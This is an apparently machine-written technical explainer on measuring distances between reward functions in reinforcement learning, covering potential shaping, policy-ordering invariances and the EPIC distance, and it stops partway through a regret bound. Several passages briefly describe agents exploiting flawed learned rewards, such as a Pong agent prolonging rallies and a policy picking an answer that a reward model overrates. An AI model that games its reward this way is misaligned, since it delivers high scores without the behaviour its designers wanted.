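# Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

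## What does it mean to compare two reward functions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical reward. The reward function is the rule that sets those numbers. It defines the task, so the same agent in the same surroundings may learn to do something different if the rule changes. In a game, the reward can be the score. For most practical tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule down, so researchers fit a reward function to data from people and then need to find out how close it is to the one they wanted. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other is a poor way to do this, because two reward functions with very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour, and two with nearly the same numbers can lead to opposite behaviour.

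### The model and its terms

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions with partly random outcomes. An MDP consists of a set of states; a set of actions; transition dynamics, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action; a distribution over starting states; a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each transition from state s to state s′ by action a; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

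One example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery is charged, low or flat. At each step the robot either cleans or goes to its dock. Cleaning earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Cleaning on a full charge leaves the battery low, and docking restores the charge. Cleaning on a low battery is equally likely to leave it low or flat. Once the battery is flat, the robot is stuck and earns 0 from then on. The robot starts charged, and γ is 0.9.

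A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy traces out a trajectory, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Because chance affects the return, we compare policies by their expected return, J. For a robot that alternates between cleaning and docking, J is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26. For a robot that always cleans, let V be the expected return from a low battery. Then V = 1 + 0.9 × ½ × V, so V is about 1.82 and J = 1 + 0.9 × 1.82, or about 2.64. Alternating is an optimal policy here because no other policy has a higher J. Regret is the expected return, measured by the true reward function, that is lost by following one policy instead of a better one, so the robot that always cleans has a regret of about 2.6. The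 policy ordering is the ranking of all possible policies by J.

### Where learned rewards come from

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of goals that are hard to write as a reward function. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. In reward learning, researchers try to learn the function from human data instead.

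In inverse reinforcement learning, the data are demonstrations. An algorithm assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so, and infers a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called the main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere always fits, because every policy is optimal for it.

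The other main kind is pairwise preferences. Christiano's team showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. To turn the answers into a reward function they assumed that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the total learned reward over each clip. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and training adjusts the reward function until the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the team taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Developers of language models use the same recipe, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, such data can only reveal differences in reward: add the same constant to every response's score and every predicted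 choice stays as it was.

So neither kind of data singles out one reward function, and some of the differences among the functions that fit are harmless. To test a learning method, researchers usually write down a "true" reward function, generate artificial demonstrations or preferences from it, and check how closely the method recovers it. When the data come from real people, there is no known true function to check against. For that case, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, suggest comparing the functions learned by different methods with one another, on the grounds that a result several methods agree on is more likely to be right. Methods that share a wrong assumption may well make the same errors, though. Both kinds of check require researchers to decide what counts as close.

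### Why the obvious comparisons fail

The L2 distance, or Euclidean distance, takes the difference between the two rewards for each transition, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, reject it using two short examples. In the first, multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies every expected return by 100, so the vacuum cleaner's 5.26 and 2.64 become 526 and 264 and the policy ordering does not change. But the L2 distance between R and 100R is 99 times the length of R, and larger multipliers increase it without limit. The second example divides R by 1,000 and compares the result with its negative. Negating the rewards makes never cleaning the robot's best policy and reverses the whole ordering (unless R gave all policies the same expected return). Yet the distance between these two reward functions is only 1/500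 of the length of R, which makes them nearly 50,000 times closer together than R and 100R.

Rescaling both functions to the same length before subtracting would fix this example but not the general problem, because scale is only one of several things that can change without affecting the policy ordering. Switching to another existing formula doesn't help much either. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) raises the same objection to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference between probability distributions.

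The routine test in machine learning is to set some data aside and count how often the model predicts it correctly. For a learned reward, that means predicting which clip or response people preferred. A good score shows the reward function is accurate on data like the test data, but optimisation then moves the agent away from that data. Suppose a reward model scores 999 of 1,000 possible answers correctly and rates one bad answer far too highly. A random test will seldom include the bad answer, but a policy that maximises the model's score will give it every time. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the quantity that matters is the loss of true utility at the answer the optimiser selects, and a small average error puts no useful limit on that loss.

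Christiano and colleagues ran into this in 2017 with the video game Pong. When they trained the reward function only on comparisons from the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. To avoid this, they kept collecting comparisons as the agent changed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the problem more generally. If the reward model cannot match the human reward exactly, the best fit on one policy's output is no longer the best fit once the policy changes, and even unlimited data and training may not lead to the optimal policy.

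Most reward-learning papers have relied on a test that avoids both of these problems. Researchers train a policy on the learned reward function, then measure its return under the true one. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. It measures behaviour, but it takes a lot of computation, since every reward function tested needs its own run of reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show whether a low return comes from the reward function or from the training. If the vacuum cleaner's training algorithm never finds the dock, it will end up with the policy that always cleans, and a tester who sees a return of 2.64 where 5.26 was possible may blame a perfectly good reward function. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), likewise criticises the method because its results are sensitive to the choice of optimisation algorithm and to randomness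 in the environment.

A worse problem is that bad reward functions can pass the test. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach states A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned a reward function that ranks A first, C second and B last. In the test the agent goes to A, as the user wishes, so its regret is zero. If A is no longer reachable at deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. No amount of testing with A reachable would have exposed this error, however good the optimiser.

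Something similar happens with learned reward functions. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained one on an expert's moves in a simple grid world. They found that in an altered version of the grid, it would lead the agent to an object that destroys the goal, giving a true return of zero.

Even in an unchanged environment, the choice of policy used to judge a reward function matters. Many methods train a policy alongside the reward function, and that policy can do well even when a new policy trained on the same reward function does badly. Gleave and colleagues tested two reward functions learned by a form of inverse reinforcement learning in a maze task. The policies trained alongside them earned true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the same two functions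 earned −27.3 and −30.7. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) experimented with a simulated running robot. The longer they trained the original policy between rounds of comparisons, the better it did, and the worse a new policy did on the resulting reward function. They suspect that the comparisons came to consist almost entirely of competent running, so the reward function gave little useful guidance to an untrained policy. The effect did not show up clearly in their small tabular environments.

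McKinney and colleagues conclude that researchers should retrain policies more often as a check. That would catch the failures they describe, but it takes more computing, and the answer can still depend on how long the retraining runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that its corrected reward functions mostly held up when new policies were trained on them. In a glucose-monitoring task, though, performance got worse once training ran for substantially more steps than the correction process had used.

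Some recent work scores reward functions without training a policy on them. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) rank 500 trajectories by the learned reward and again by the true one, then compute Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. This takes little compute, and the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the result. However, it tests the learned reward only on a fixed sample of trajectories, which come from a policy at various stages of learning the true reward and so may not include the odd behaviour that only the learned reward would encourage.

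### What a useful distance would look like

How close two reward functions are depends on what they have to agree about. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders several measures from weak to strong. The weakest counts only the loss from taking the action that the estimate ranks highest, and the strongest compares all the values. If actions A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0 and learned values of 2, 0 and 1, the weakest measure is zero because both functions rank A first, so it misses the swap of B and C. The L2 distance is about 1.4, so it detects the swap, but it also puts learned values of 200, 100 and 0 about 221 away from the true ones, even though multiplying by 100 doesn't change the ranking. Ideally, a measure would detect the swap and ignore the multiplication.

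The mathematical object that permits this is a pseudometric. It is a function d that gives a non-negative number to each pair of reward functions and meets three conditions:

- d(R₁, R₁) = 0
- d(R₁, R₂) = d(R₂, R₁)
- d(R₁, R₃) ≤ d(R₁, R₂) + d(R₂, R₃), the triangle inequality

A metric, the more familiar kind of distance, has to satisfy one more condition, that d is zero only when the two functions are identical. This would force a positive distance between R and 100R, which was the problem with L2. Little is lost by dropping the condition, because two functions at distance zero are still interchangeable when measuring distances to other functions. If d(R, R′) = 0, the triangle inequality gives d(R, X) ≤ d(R′, X) for any third function X, and swapping R and R′ gives the reverse inequality, so the two distances are equal.

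The triangle inequality also makes a proxy useful when the true reward takes a lot of resources to evaluate. Once a benchmark's builders have constructed a proxy within distance ε of the true reward, anyone can measure a learned reward's distance from the proxy and add ε to get an upper limit on its distance from the true reward.

Skalse (2025) acknowledges in his summary of *STARC* that being a pseudometric is a weak requirement. A function that gives zero for every pair of rewards qualifies, but it is useless. Gleave and colleagues therefore add further requirements. The distance should be zero between reward functions that differ only in harmless ways, and it should take little computation to estimate. It should not vary much with the coverage distribution, which is the distribution of transitions used for the comparison. It should also predict how well policies trained on the learned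 reward will do. They designed their distance, EPIC, to meet these requirements.

Skalse states the aim in terms of regret. Suppose an agent moves from one policy to another that is at least as good under R₂. A distance d is "sound" if the resulting loss under R₁, as a share of the gap between R₁'s best and worst policies, is never more than a constant times d(R₁, R₂). It is "complete" if, for every pair of reward functions, some such move loses at least another positive constant times d(R₁, R₂). It matters that these definitions cover any two policies, not just optimal ones. In the three-state example, moving from B to C is an improvement under the learned values but loses half the available range under the true ones, so a sound distance between the two functions cannot be zero, even while A is open and the agent behaves perfectly.

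No distance that ignores the environment can give a positive lower bound on regret in every environment. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment that jumps to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies have the same expected return there, so regret is zero for any pair of reward functions, however different. A designer can leave the transition dynamics out of the distance so that it carries over to unseen environments, or include them and aim for both upper and lower bounds on regret in one environment.

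## Which changes to a reward function leave the ranking of policies unchanged?

In a fixed environment, three kinds of change leave the ranking of policies by expected return unchanged. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Potential shaping adds a term to each transition that depends only on the states at its two ends. Next-state redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, any two reward functions that rank all policies the same way differ by some combination of these changes. If the transition dynamics may vary, redistribution can change the ranking. If only the best policies have to stay the same, many more changes are allowed.

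### Scaling and shaping

Positive scaling multiplies every policy's expected return J by the same factor, as with R and 100R, so the ranking stays as it was.

Shaping begins with a function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. The shaped reward function is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On each step the agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole trajectory the added terms come to

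(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

When the discounted shaping terms γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) are added up along a trajectory, the γΦ(s₁) in the first term cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the potentials of later states cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the total over an infinite trajectory is −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return J by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state.

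Adding a constant k to every reward is a special case, with Φ equal to −k/(1 − γ) in every state. It raises every J by k/(1 − γ), but only if the constant is added at every step forever. The robot vacuum cleaner's J was about 5.26 if it alternated between cleaning and docking and 2.64 if it always cleaned. Subtracting 1 from every reward, including the zeros the robot earns once its battery is flat, lowers both figures by 10, to −4.74 and −7.36. If the designer instead ends the episode when the battery goes flat, the subtraction ends there too. Always cleaning is then worth 0 and alternating is still worth −4.74, so the order of the two policies reverses. For this reason, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require Φ to be zero in terminal states, which the agent can't leave and where it earns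 nothing.

### A two-state example

Suppose an agent can move freely between two states, X and Y, or stay where it is. It gets a reward of 1 for staying in Y and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to go to Y and stay there. Now suppose we shape the rewards with a potential function Φ, where Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 10.

| Move | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
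|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Go from X to Y | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Stay in Y | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Go from Y to X | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

Shaping doesn't change the best policy here, even though the last column might look like a different task because it rewards the agent for arriving in Y and not for being there. The optimal value of a state is the expected return from that state under the best policy. Before shaping, it is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 for Y, and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for X, which is one step away. After shaping, staying in Y gives no reward, so the value of Y is 0 and the value of X is 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. Each state's value has fallen by exactly its potential.

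Potential shaping does not change how much better one action is than another in the same state. In X, going to Y at once is worth 9 and waiting one step first is worth 8.1, both before and after shaping. In Y, staying is worth 1.9 more than leaving under both reward functions (10 against 8.1 before shaping, and 0 against −1.9 after). An action's advantage is its expected return minus the value of the state where the agent takes it, and potential shaping preserves the advantages of every policy, optimal or not.

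Shaping can still make a task easier or harder to learn. If Φ equals the optimal values, 9 for X and 10 for Y, the shaped reward is 0 for each correct move, −0.9 for staying in X and −1.9 for leaving Y. An agent that looked only one step ahead would then behave perfectly. Designers rarely know the optimal values, but they can use a guess for Φ. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, a learner that adds Φ to its initial estimates of what each action is worth makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. Two reward functions that rank policies identically may therefore give different results when researchers train on them for a limited time, which is another reason to be wary of judging a reward function by the policy it produces.

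### Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem

Shaping rewards are hints that designers add to speed up learning, and badly chosen hints can change the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. Let F(s, a, s′) be any term that a designer might add to the reward. Their theorem has two directions:

- If F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some Φ, adding F to any reward function leaves the optimal policies the same under all transition dynamics.
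- If F does not have this form, there is some reward function and some transition dynamics for which adding F changes the optimal policies.

The telescoping sum proves the first direction, because the cancellation happens along every trajectory, however likely or unlikely the dynamics make it.

As an example of the second, suppose a designer tries to draw the agent towards Y by adding the 9 for entering it but leaves out the other terms in the table. Staying in Y is still worth 10. Shuttling between the two states, starting from Y, is now worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.9³ × 9 + …, or about 42.6, so the best policy is to keep shuttling forever. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to terms that do not come from a potential. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the added rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero. With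 discounting, each term counts at its discounted value, so the loop from X to Y and back adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 under the full shaping term and 9 under the bonus alone.

In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) turn this intuition into a version of vector calculus. They treat states as the nodes of a graph and possible transitions as its edges. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is then a discounted gradient of Φ, much as the slope of a hillside is the gradient of its height, and the return of a trajectory is the line integral of the reward along it. The total climb between two points on a hillside is the same along every path. Similarly, they call a reward function conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same starting state have the same return, and they prove that the conservative reward functions are exactly the shaping terms with a bounded Φ.

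This result helps explain the second direction of the 1999 theorem. If F is not a shaping term, then two routes out of some state collect different totals of F. We can then choose dynamics that let the agent take either route and a reward function that gives both the same return. Adding F breaks the tie, so one of the two previously optimal choices is no longer optimal.

The calculus also provides a local test. From X, the agent can reach Y in exactly two steps by waiting and then going, or by going and then staying. Under the full shaping term, the discounted totals for these routes are 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and 9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 8.1. Under the bonus alone, they are 8.1 and 9. Jenner and colleagues define the curl of a reward function as the difference between two such totals, and every shaping term has zero curl. Conversely, a term with zero curl is a shaping term if the agent can always take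 any two transitions out of a state and reach a common state with one more step from each, as it can here. In that case, checking pairs of two-step routes is enough to show that a term leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

The second direction in its original form assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, but real designers usually know something. In a grid world, for instance, they may not know where the walls are but do know that the agent can't jump across the map. Jenner and colleagues show that such knowledge often doesn't make any more additions safe. Potential shaping remains the only safe addition provided that, whenever a state has two possible successors, the designer can't rule out that different actions lead to them.

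The theorem allows the dynamics to vary but requires γ to stay fixed, because even a small change in γ can change which policy is best. If Φ(Y) is 1,000 in the two-state example, the reward is 900 for entering Y, −1,000 for leaving it and −99 for each step spent staying there. With γ at 0.9, going to Y and staying has a return of 900 − 0.9 × 990 = 9, as before. With γ at 0.901, the same behaviour has a return of 900 − 0.901 × 1,000 = −1, so the agent does better by staying in X, where the return is 0. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a similar example with three states to show that with any mismatch in γ, however slight, a large enough potential can overwhelm the original reward.

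### Moving reward between next states

Suppose an agent chooses an action whose outcome depends on a fair coin that has not yet landed. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for either outcome, and another gives 2 for heads and 0 for tails. The average reward is 1 in both cases, and J is the expected return, so every policy has the same J under both functions. The returns of individual trajectories still differ, which would give a risk-averse person a reason to care which function applied, but expected return does not account for risk.

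*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* calls the change from R₁ to R₂ an S′-redistribution if, for every state s and action a, R₁(s, a, s′) and R₂(s, a, s′) have the same average over next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. Impossible transitions have no weight, so their rewards can take any values.

Unlike shaping, redistribution is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies only under the dynamics used to calculate the averages. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the rewards of 2 and 0 average 1.8, while the rewards of 1 and 1 still average 1. A change in dynamics can even make two redistributed reward functions favor opposite actions. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper describes a grid world with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of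 these outcomes, and another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1. If both functions reverse the signs for leftward moves and give 0 for moves straight up or down, every action has the same average reward under either function on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the agent always goes straight, the first function rewards moving right and the second rewards moving left.

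Skalse and colleagues prove that if two environments have different transition probabilities for some state and action, redistributing reward among the possible next states can give that action any average reward in one environment without changing its average in the other. In the coin example, a designer could choose payments for heads and tails that average 1 on the fair coin and −100 on the biased one.

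### Why nothing else preserves the whole ranking

To see that the list of three is complete, it helps to separate what a policy does from what the reward function pays for it. A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

d(s, a) = the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × P(the agent is in s and takes a at time t).

If r(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, then the expected return J is the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions. This sum is the dot product of two lists of numbers, d from the policy and r from the reward function.

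The next table shows the visit counts for four policies in the two-state example, with the agent equally likely to start in X or Y.

| Policy | Stay in X | X to Y | Stay in Y | Y to X | J, original | J, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Y and stay | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Always stay put | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Always switch | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Go to X and stay | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −5 |

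The shaped rewards lower every policy's J by 5, the average of the two potentials, so the order of the policies and the differences in J between them stay the same.

A policy's four visit counts must satisfy one equation for each state. The discounted number of visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted number of moves into it. For the policy that goes to X and stays, the equation for X is 9.5 = 0.5 + 0.9 × 10. Two equations on four numbers leave two dimensions, and the occupancy measures of all possible policies, including random ones, fill a flat four-sided shape whose corners are the four rows of the table. In general, with |S| states and |A| actions, occupancy measures lie in a space of |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

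The reward function can be pictured as an arrow, and J measures how far each policy's point lies in the arrow's direction. Changing the arrow at right angles to the flat shape changes every policy's J by the same amount. Shaping terms are the changes to average rewards that do this. Shaping and redistribution together form a linear subspace of reward functions, because adding two such changes, or multiplying one by any number, gives another. In the two-state example, a reward function has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries. Each action leads to only one place, so four entries belong to impossible transitions, and redistribution can change them freely. Shaping accounts for two of the remaining four dimensions, which leaves two, or |S|(|A| − 1), that can affect the ranking. Scaling changes only the arrow's length, so the ranking depends only on its direction within those two dimensions.

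In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that two reward functions give the same ranking of policies in a given environment exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and next-state redistribution turns one into the other. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

Two reward functions that rank all policies identically can differ only by the three changes. The occupancy measures fill a solid region of their |S|(|A| − 1)-dimensional space, and J is linear on that region. Two linear functions that put all the points of such a region in the same order can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant, so J₁ = aJ₂ + b with a > 0. Multiplying R₂ by a and shaping it with a constant potential of −b therefore makes the two reward functions give every policy the same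 J. Among average rewards, the changes that leave every J as it was have |S| − 1 dimensions. Shaping terms whose average starting potential is zero are among these changes and also have |S| − 1 dimensions, so the two sets are the same. Shaping can therefore make the average rewards match, and any difference that remains is redistribution by definition.

Combining the three changes can alter a reward function in ways that none of them can alone. Many designers use reward functions R(s, a) that ignore the next state. Redistribution can't alter such a function without making it depend on s′, and neither can shaping unless Φ is constant. Together, they can add γ times the average potential of the next state, minus Φ(s), which depends only on s and a. Checking the changes one at a time would therefore miss most of the equivalences between functions of this kind.

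None of the three changes depends on the starting distribution. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that two reward functions that rank policies the same way for one starting distribution therefore do so for all of them, as long as every state remains reachable.

### Keeping only the best policies the same

A user who could count on the agent to find an optimal policy might not care how the other policies are ranked, and many more changes would then be acceptable. In the two-state example, suppose the designer adds a penalty of 5 for leaving Y. The best policy never leaves Y, so it remains the best. Now consider a policy that always goes from X to Y and, once in Y, leaves with probability 1/2 at each step. Starting in X, it is worth about 3.1 under the original rewards, more than the 0 from staying in X forever. With the penalty, it is worth about −12.4 and staying in X is still worth 0, so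 the ranking of these two policies reverses.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* gives the exact condition. R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ in an environment if and only if there is a function Ψ of states such that, for every state s and action a,

average over next states s′ of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁. Ψ plays the part of the new optimal values. The condition requires each action that was optimal to achieve the new value of its state, and every other action to fall short of it by any amount. In the example, Ψ(X) = 9 and Ψ(Y) = 10 will do. Leaving Y now gives −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1, well below 10, and going to Y and staying there still give exactly 9 and 10. Skalse and colleagues call the changes that meet this condition optimality-preserving transformations. All three changes that preserve the ranking are among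 them.

Sorting reward functions by their optimal policies classifies them very coarsely. In each state, the set of optimal actions can be any non-empty set of actions, so there are only (2^|A| − 1)^|S| classes, a count that appears in Skalse and Abate's 2023 proofs. The two-state example has 3² = 9 classes, which correspond to the four corners of the four-sided shape, its four edges (where two corners tie for best), and the whole shape (where all policies tie). There are infinitely many policy orderings, because every direction of the arrow gives a different one.

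The finer classification is safer for most purposes. Reinforcement learning often stops short of an optimal policy, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* suggests preserving the whole ordering of policies for that reason. In the example with the penalty for leaving Y, an imperfect agent choosing between the coin-tossing policy and sitting in X would choose differently depending on its reward function.

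### Agreement in every environment

A reward function may have to guide an agent in places its designer has not seen, so it would be useful to know which pairs of functions have the same optimal policies under all dynamics. Scaling and shaping both preserve the optimal policies in this way. Ng and colleagues' theorem does not rule out other changes, because it concerns a single addition F that must preserve the optimal policies of every reward function, and an addition may do this for one reward function without doing it for all.

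Skalse and Abate give an example of two reward functions that rank policies the same way in every environment, although no combination of shaping and scaling turns one into the other. There are two states, and action a₁, taken in state s₁, can lead back to s₁ or on to s₂. R₁ gives a reward of 1 for returning and 0.5 for moving on, R₂ gives 0.5 for returning and 1 for moving on, and both give 0 for all other transitions. Whatever the transition probabilities, a₁ has a positive average reward in s₁ under both functions and nothing else is rewarded, so both rank policies by how often they take a₁ in s₁. But no single scaling constant works in every environment, because R₁ gives twice as much reward as R₂ if a₁ always returns to s₁ and half as much if it always moves on.

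This does not contradict the 1999 theorem, because adding the difference between the two functions, R₂ − R₁, preserves the optimal policies for R₁ but not for a reward function that is zero everywhere. The difference is −0.5 for returning and 0.5 for moving on. Under dynamics where a₁ always returns, adding it to the zero function lowers the reward for taking a₁ from 0 to −0.5, which changes the optimal policies.

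Skalse and Abate (2024) set out a stricter requirement, under which two reward functions must rank all probability distributions over trajectories from the same starting state the same way, including distributions that no policy could produce. The functions can then differ only by shaping and scaling. R₁ and R₂ would fail this requirement, because R₁ ranks returning above moving on and R₂ does the reverse. This disagreement never affects a decision in an actual environment, because the dynamics determine where a₁ leads and the agent can only decide whether to take it.

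## How can two rewards be compared without training a policy?

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, compares reward functions directly. It converts each function to a standard version that potential shaping cannot alter, then measures how closely the two versions correlate over a sample of transitions. Correlation does not depend on scale, so neither shaping nor scaling affects the result. The tester only needs to be able to look up both rewards for any transition, so no agent has to be trained. When Gleave and colleagues published EPIC in 2020, they believed it was the first way to evaluate reward functions quantitatively without training a policy.

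### Removing the effect of shaping

The standard version is called the canonical form. For a reward function R it is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The lowercase letters denote the transition whose reward we want. The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. The tester chooses one distribution for actions and another for states, and draws S and S′ independently from the state distribution.

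The formula is easier to read if m(s) stands for the average reward on leaving state s, and M for the average of m over all states:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

The terms γm(s′) − m(s) are potential shaping with m as the potential, and subtracting the constant γM is also shaping. The canonical form therefore ranks policies exactly as R does.

The formula also cancels any shaping that R already contains. Suppose a designer has shaped R with a potential Φ. Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers both the reward for leaving s and m(s) by 1, and these changes cancel because the formula subtracts m(s). Raising Φ(s′) by 1 raises the reward for entering s′ by γ and lowers γm(s′) by the same amount. Both changes also shift every m slightly, because the state whose potential rose is a possible next state. The last term, −γM, cancels this shift, along with any constant that the designer added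 to every reward. In their conference slides, Gleave and colleagues describe the result as the shaped version of R in which the average reward on leaving any state is zero.

In the two-state example, the agent earned 1 for staying in Y and nothing for any other move. The shaped version paid 9 for going from X to Y, −10 for going back and 0 for staying put. Let all states and actions be equally likely, and let the reward depend only on the two states, whatever the action. The original function then has m(X) = 0, m(Y) = 0.5 and M = 0.25. The shaped one has m(X) = 4.5, m(Y) = −5 and M = −0.25. With γ at 0.9, the canonical forms are:

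| Transition | From the original reward | From the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 + 0 − 0 − 0.225 = −0.225 | 0 + 4.05 − 4.5 + 0.225 = −0.225 |
| X to Y | 0 + 0.45 − 0 − 0.225 = 0.225 | 9 − 4.5 − 4.5 + 0.225 = 0.225 |
| Y to X | 0 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.225 = −0.725 | −10 + 4.05 + 5 + 0.225 = −0.725 |
| Y to Y | 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.225 = 0.725 | 0 − 4.5 + 5 + 0.225 = 0.725 |

The two columns agree on every transition, so the EPIC distance between the functions is 0.

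The averages pair actions with next states at random, so they include combinations that cannot happen, such as choosing to stay in X and ending up in Y. Gleave and colleagues allow this on purpose, since a transition that is impossible in training may become possible at deployment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function is often inaccurate on such transitions, because they lie outside its training data.

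The tester's distributions should be broad, so that no single transition has much influence. If the reward for going from x to x′ by action u is off by λ, the correction that the formula adds to any transition changes by at most λ(1 + γP(x))P(u)P(x′), where P is the probability under the tester's distributions. For an error of 1 and uniform distributions, this limit is about 0.36 with two states and two actions, and about 0.0025 with 100 states and four actions.

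### Measuring the correlation

The tester next draws transitions from a coverage distribution, for example by letting an agent act at random and recording its moves. For each transition, the tester computes both canonical rewards. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of numbers, the Pearson distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This is the EPIC distance. It is 0 when one canonical reward is a positive multiple of the other, 1 when it is a negative multiple, and √½, or about 0.71, when the two are uncorrelated. R and 100R are therefore at distance 0, and R and −R are at distance 1 even if all their rewards are tiny. The L2 distance gives the wrong result in both cases.

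An intermediate case is the two-state reward with an added penalty of 5 for going from Y to X. Its canonical form is 0.9, −0.9, −2.1 and 2.1, in the order of the table above. The correlation with the original's canonical form is about 0.76, which gives a distance of about 0.35. Both functions have the same best policy, but the penalty changes the ranking of other policies.

The formula takes a square root because 1 − ρ alone can violate the triangle inequality. Gleave and colleagues prove that D is half the L2 distance between the two sets of rewards after each is shifted to have mean 0 and scaled to have standard deviation 1. EPIC therefore removes shaping and scale from the rewards, then compares them using ordinary L2 distance.

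EPIC does not ignore next-state redistribution, because that depends on the dynamics, which EPIC leaves out.

### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose π_A is an optimal policy for R_A and π_B is an optimal policy for R_B. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the regret under R_A from following π_B instead of π_A is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

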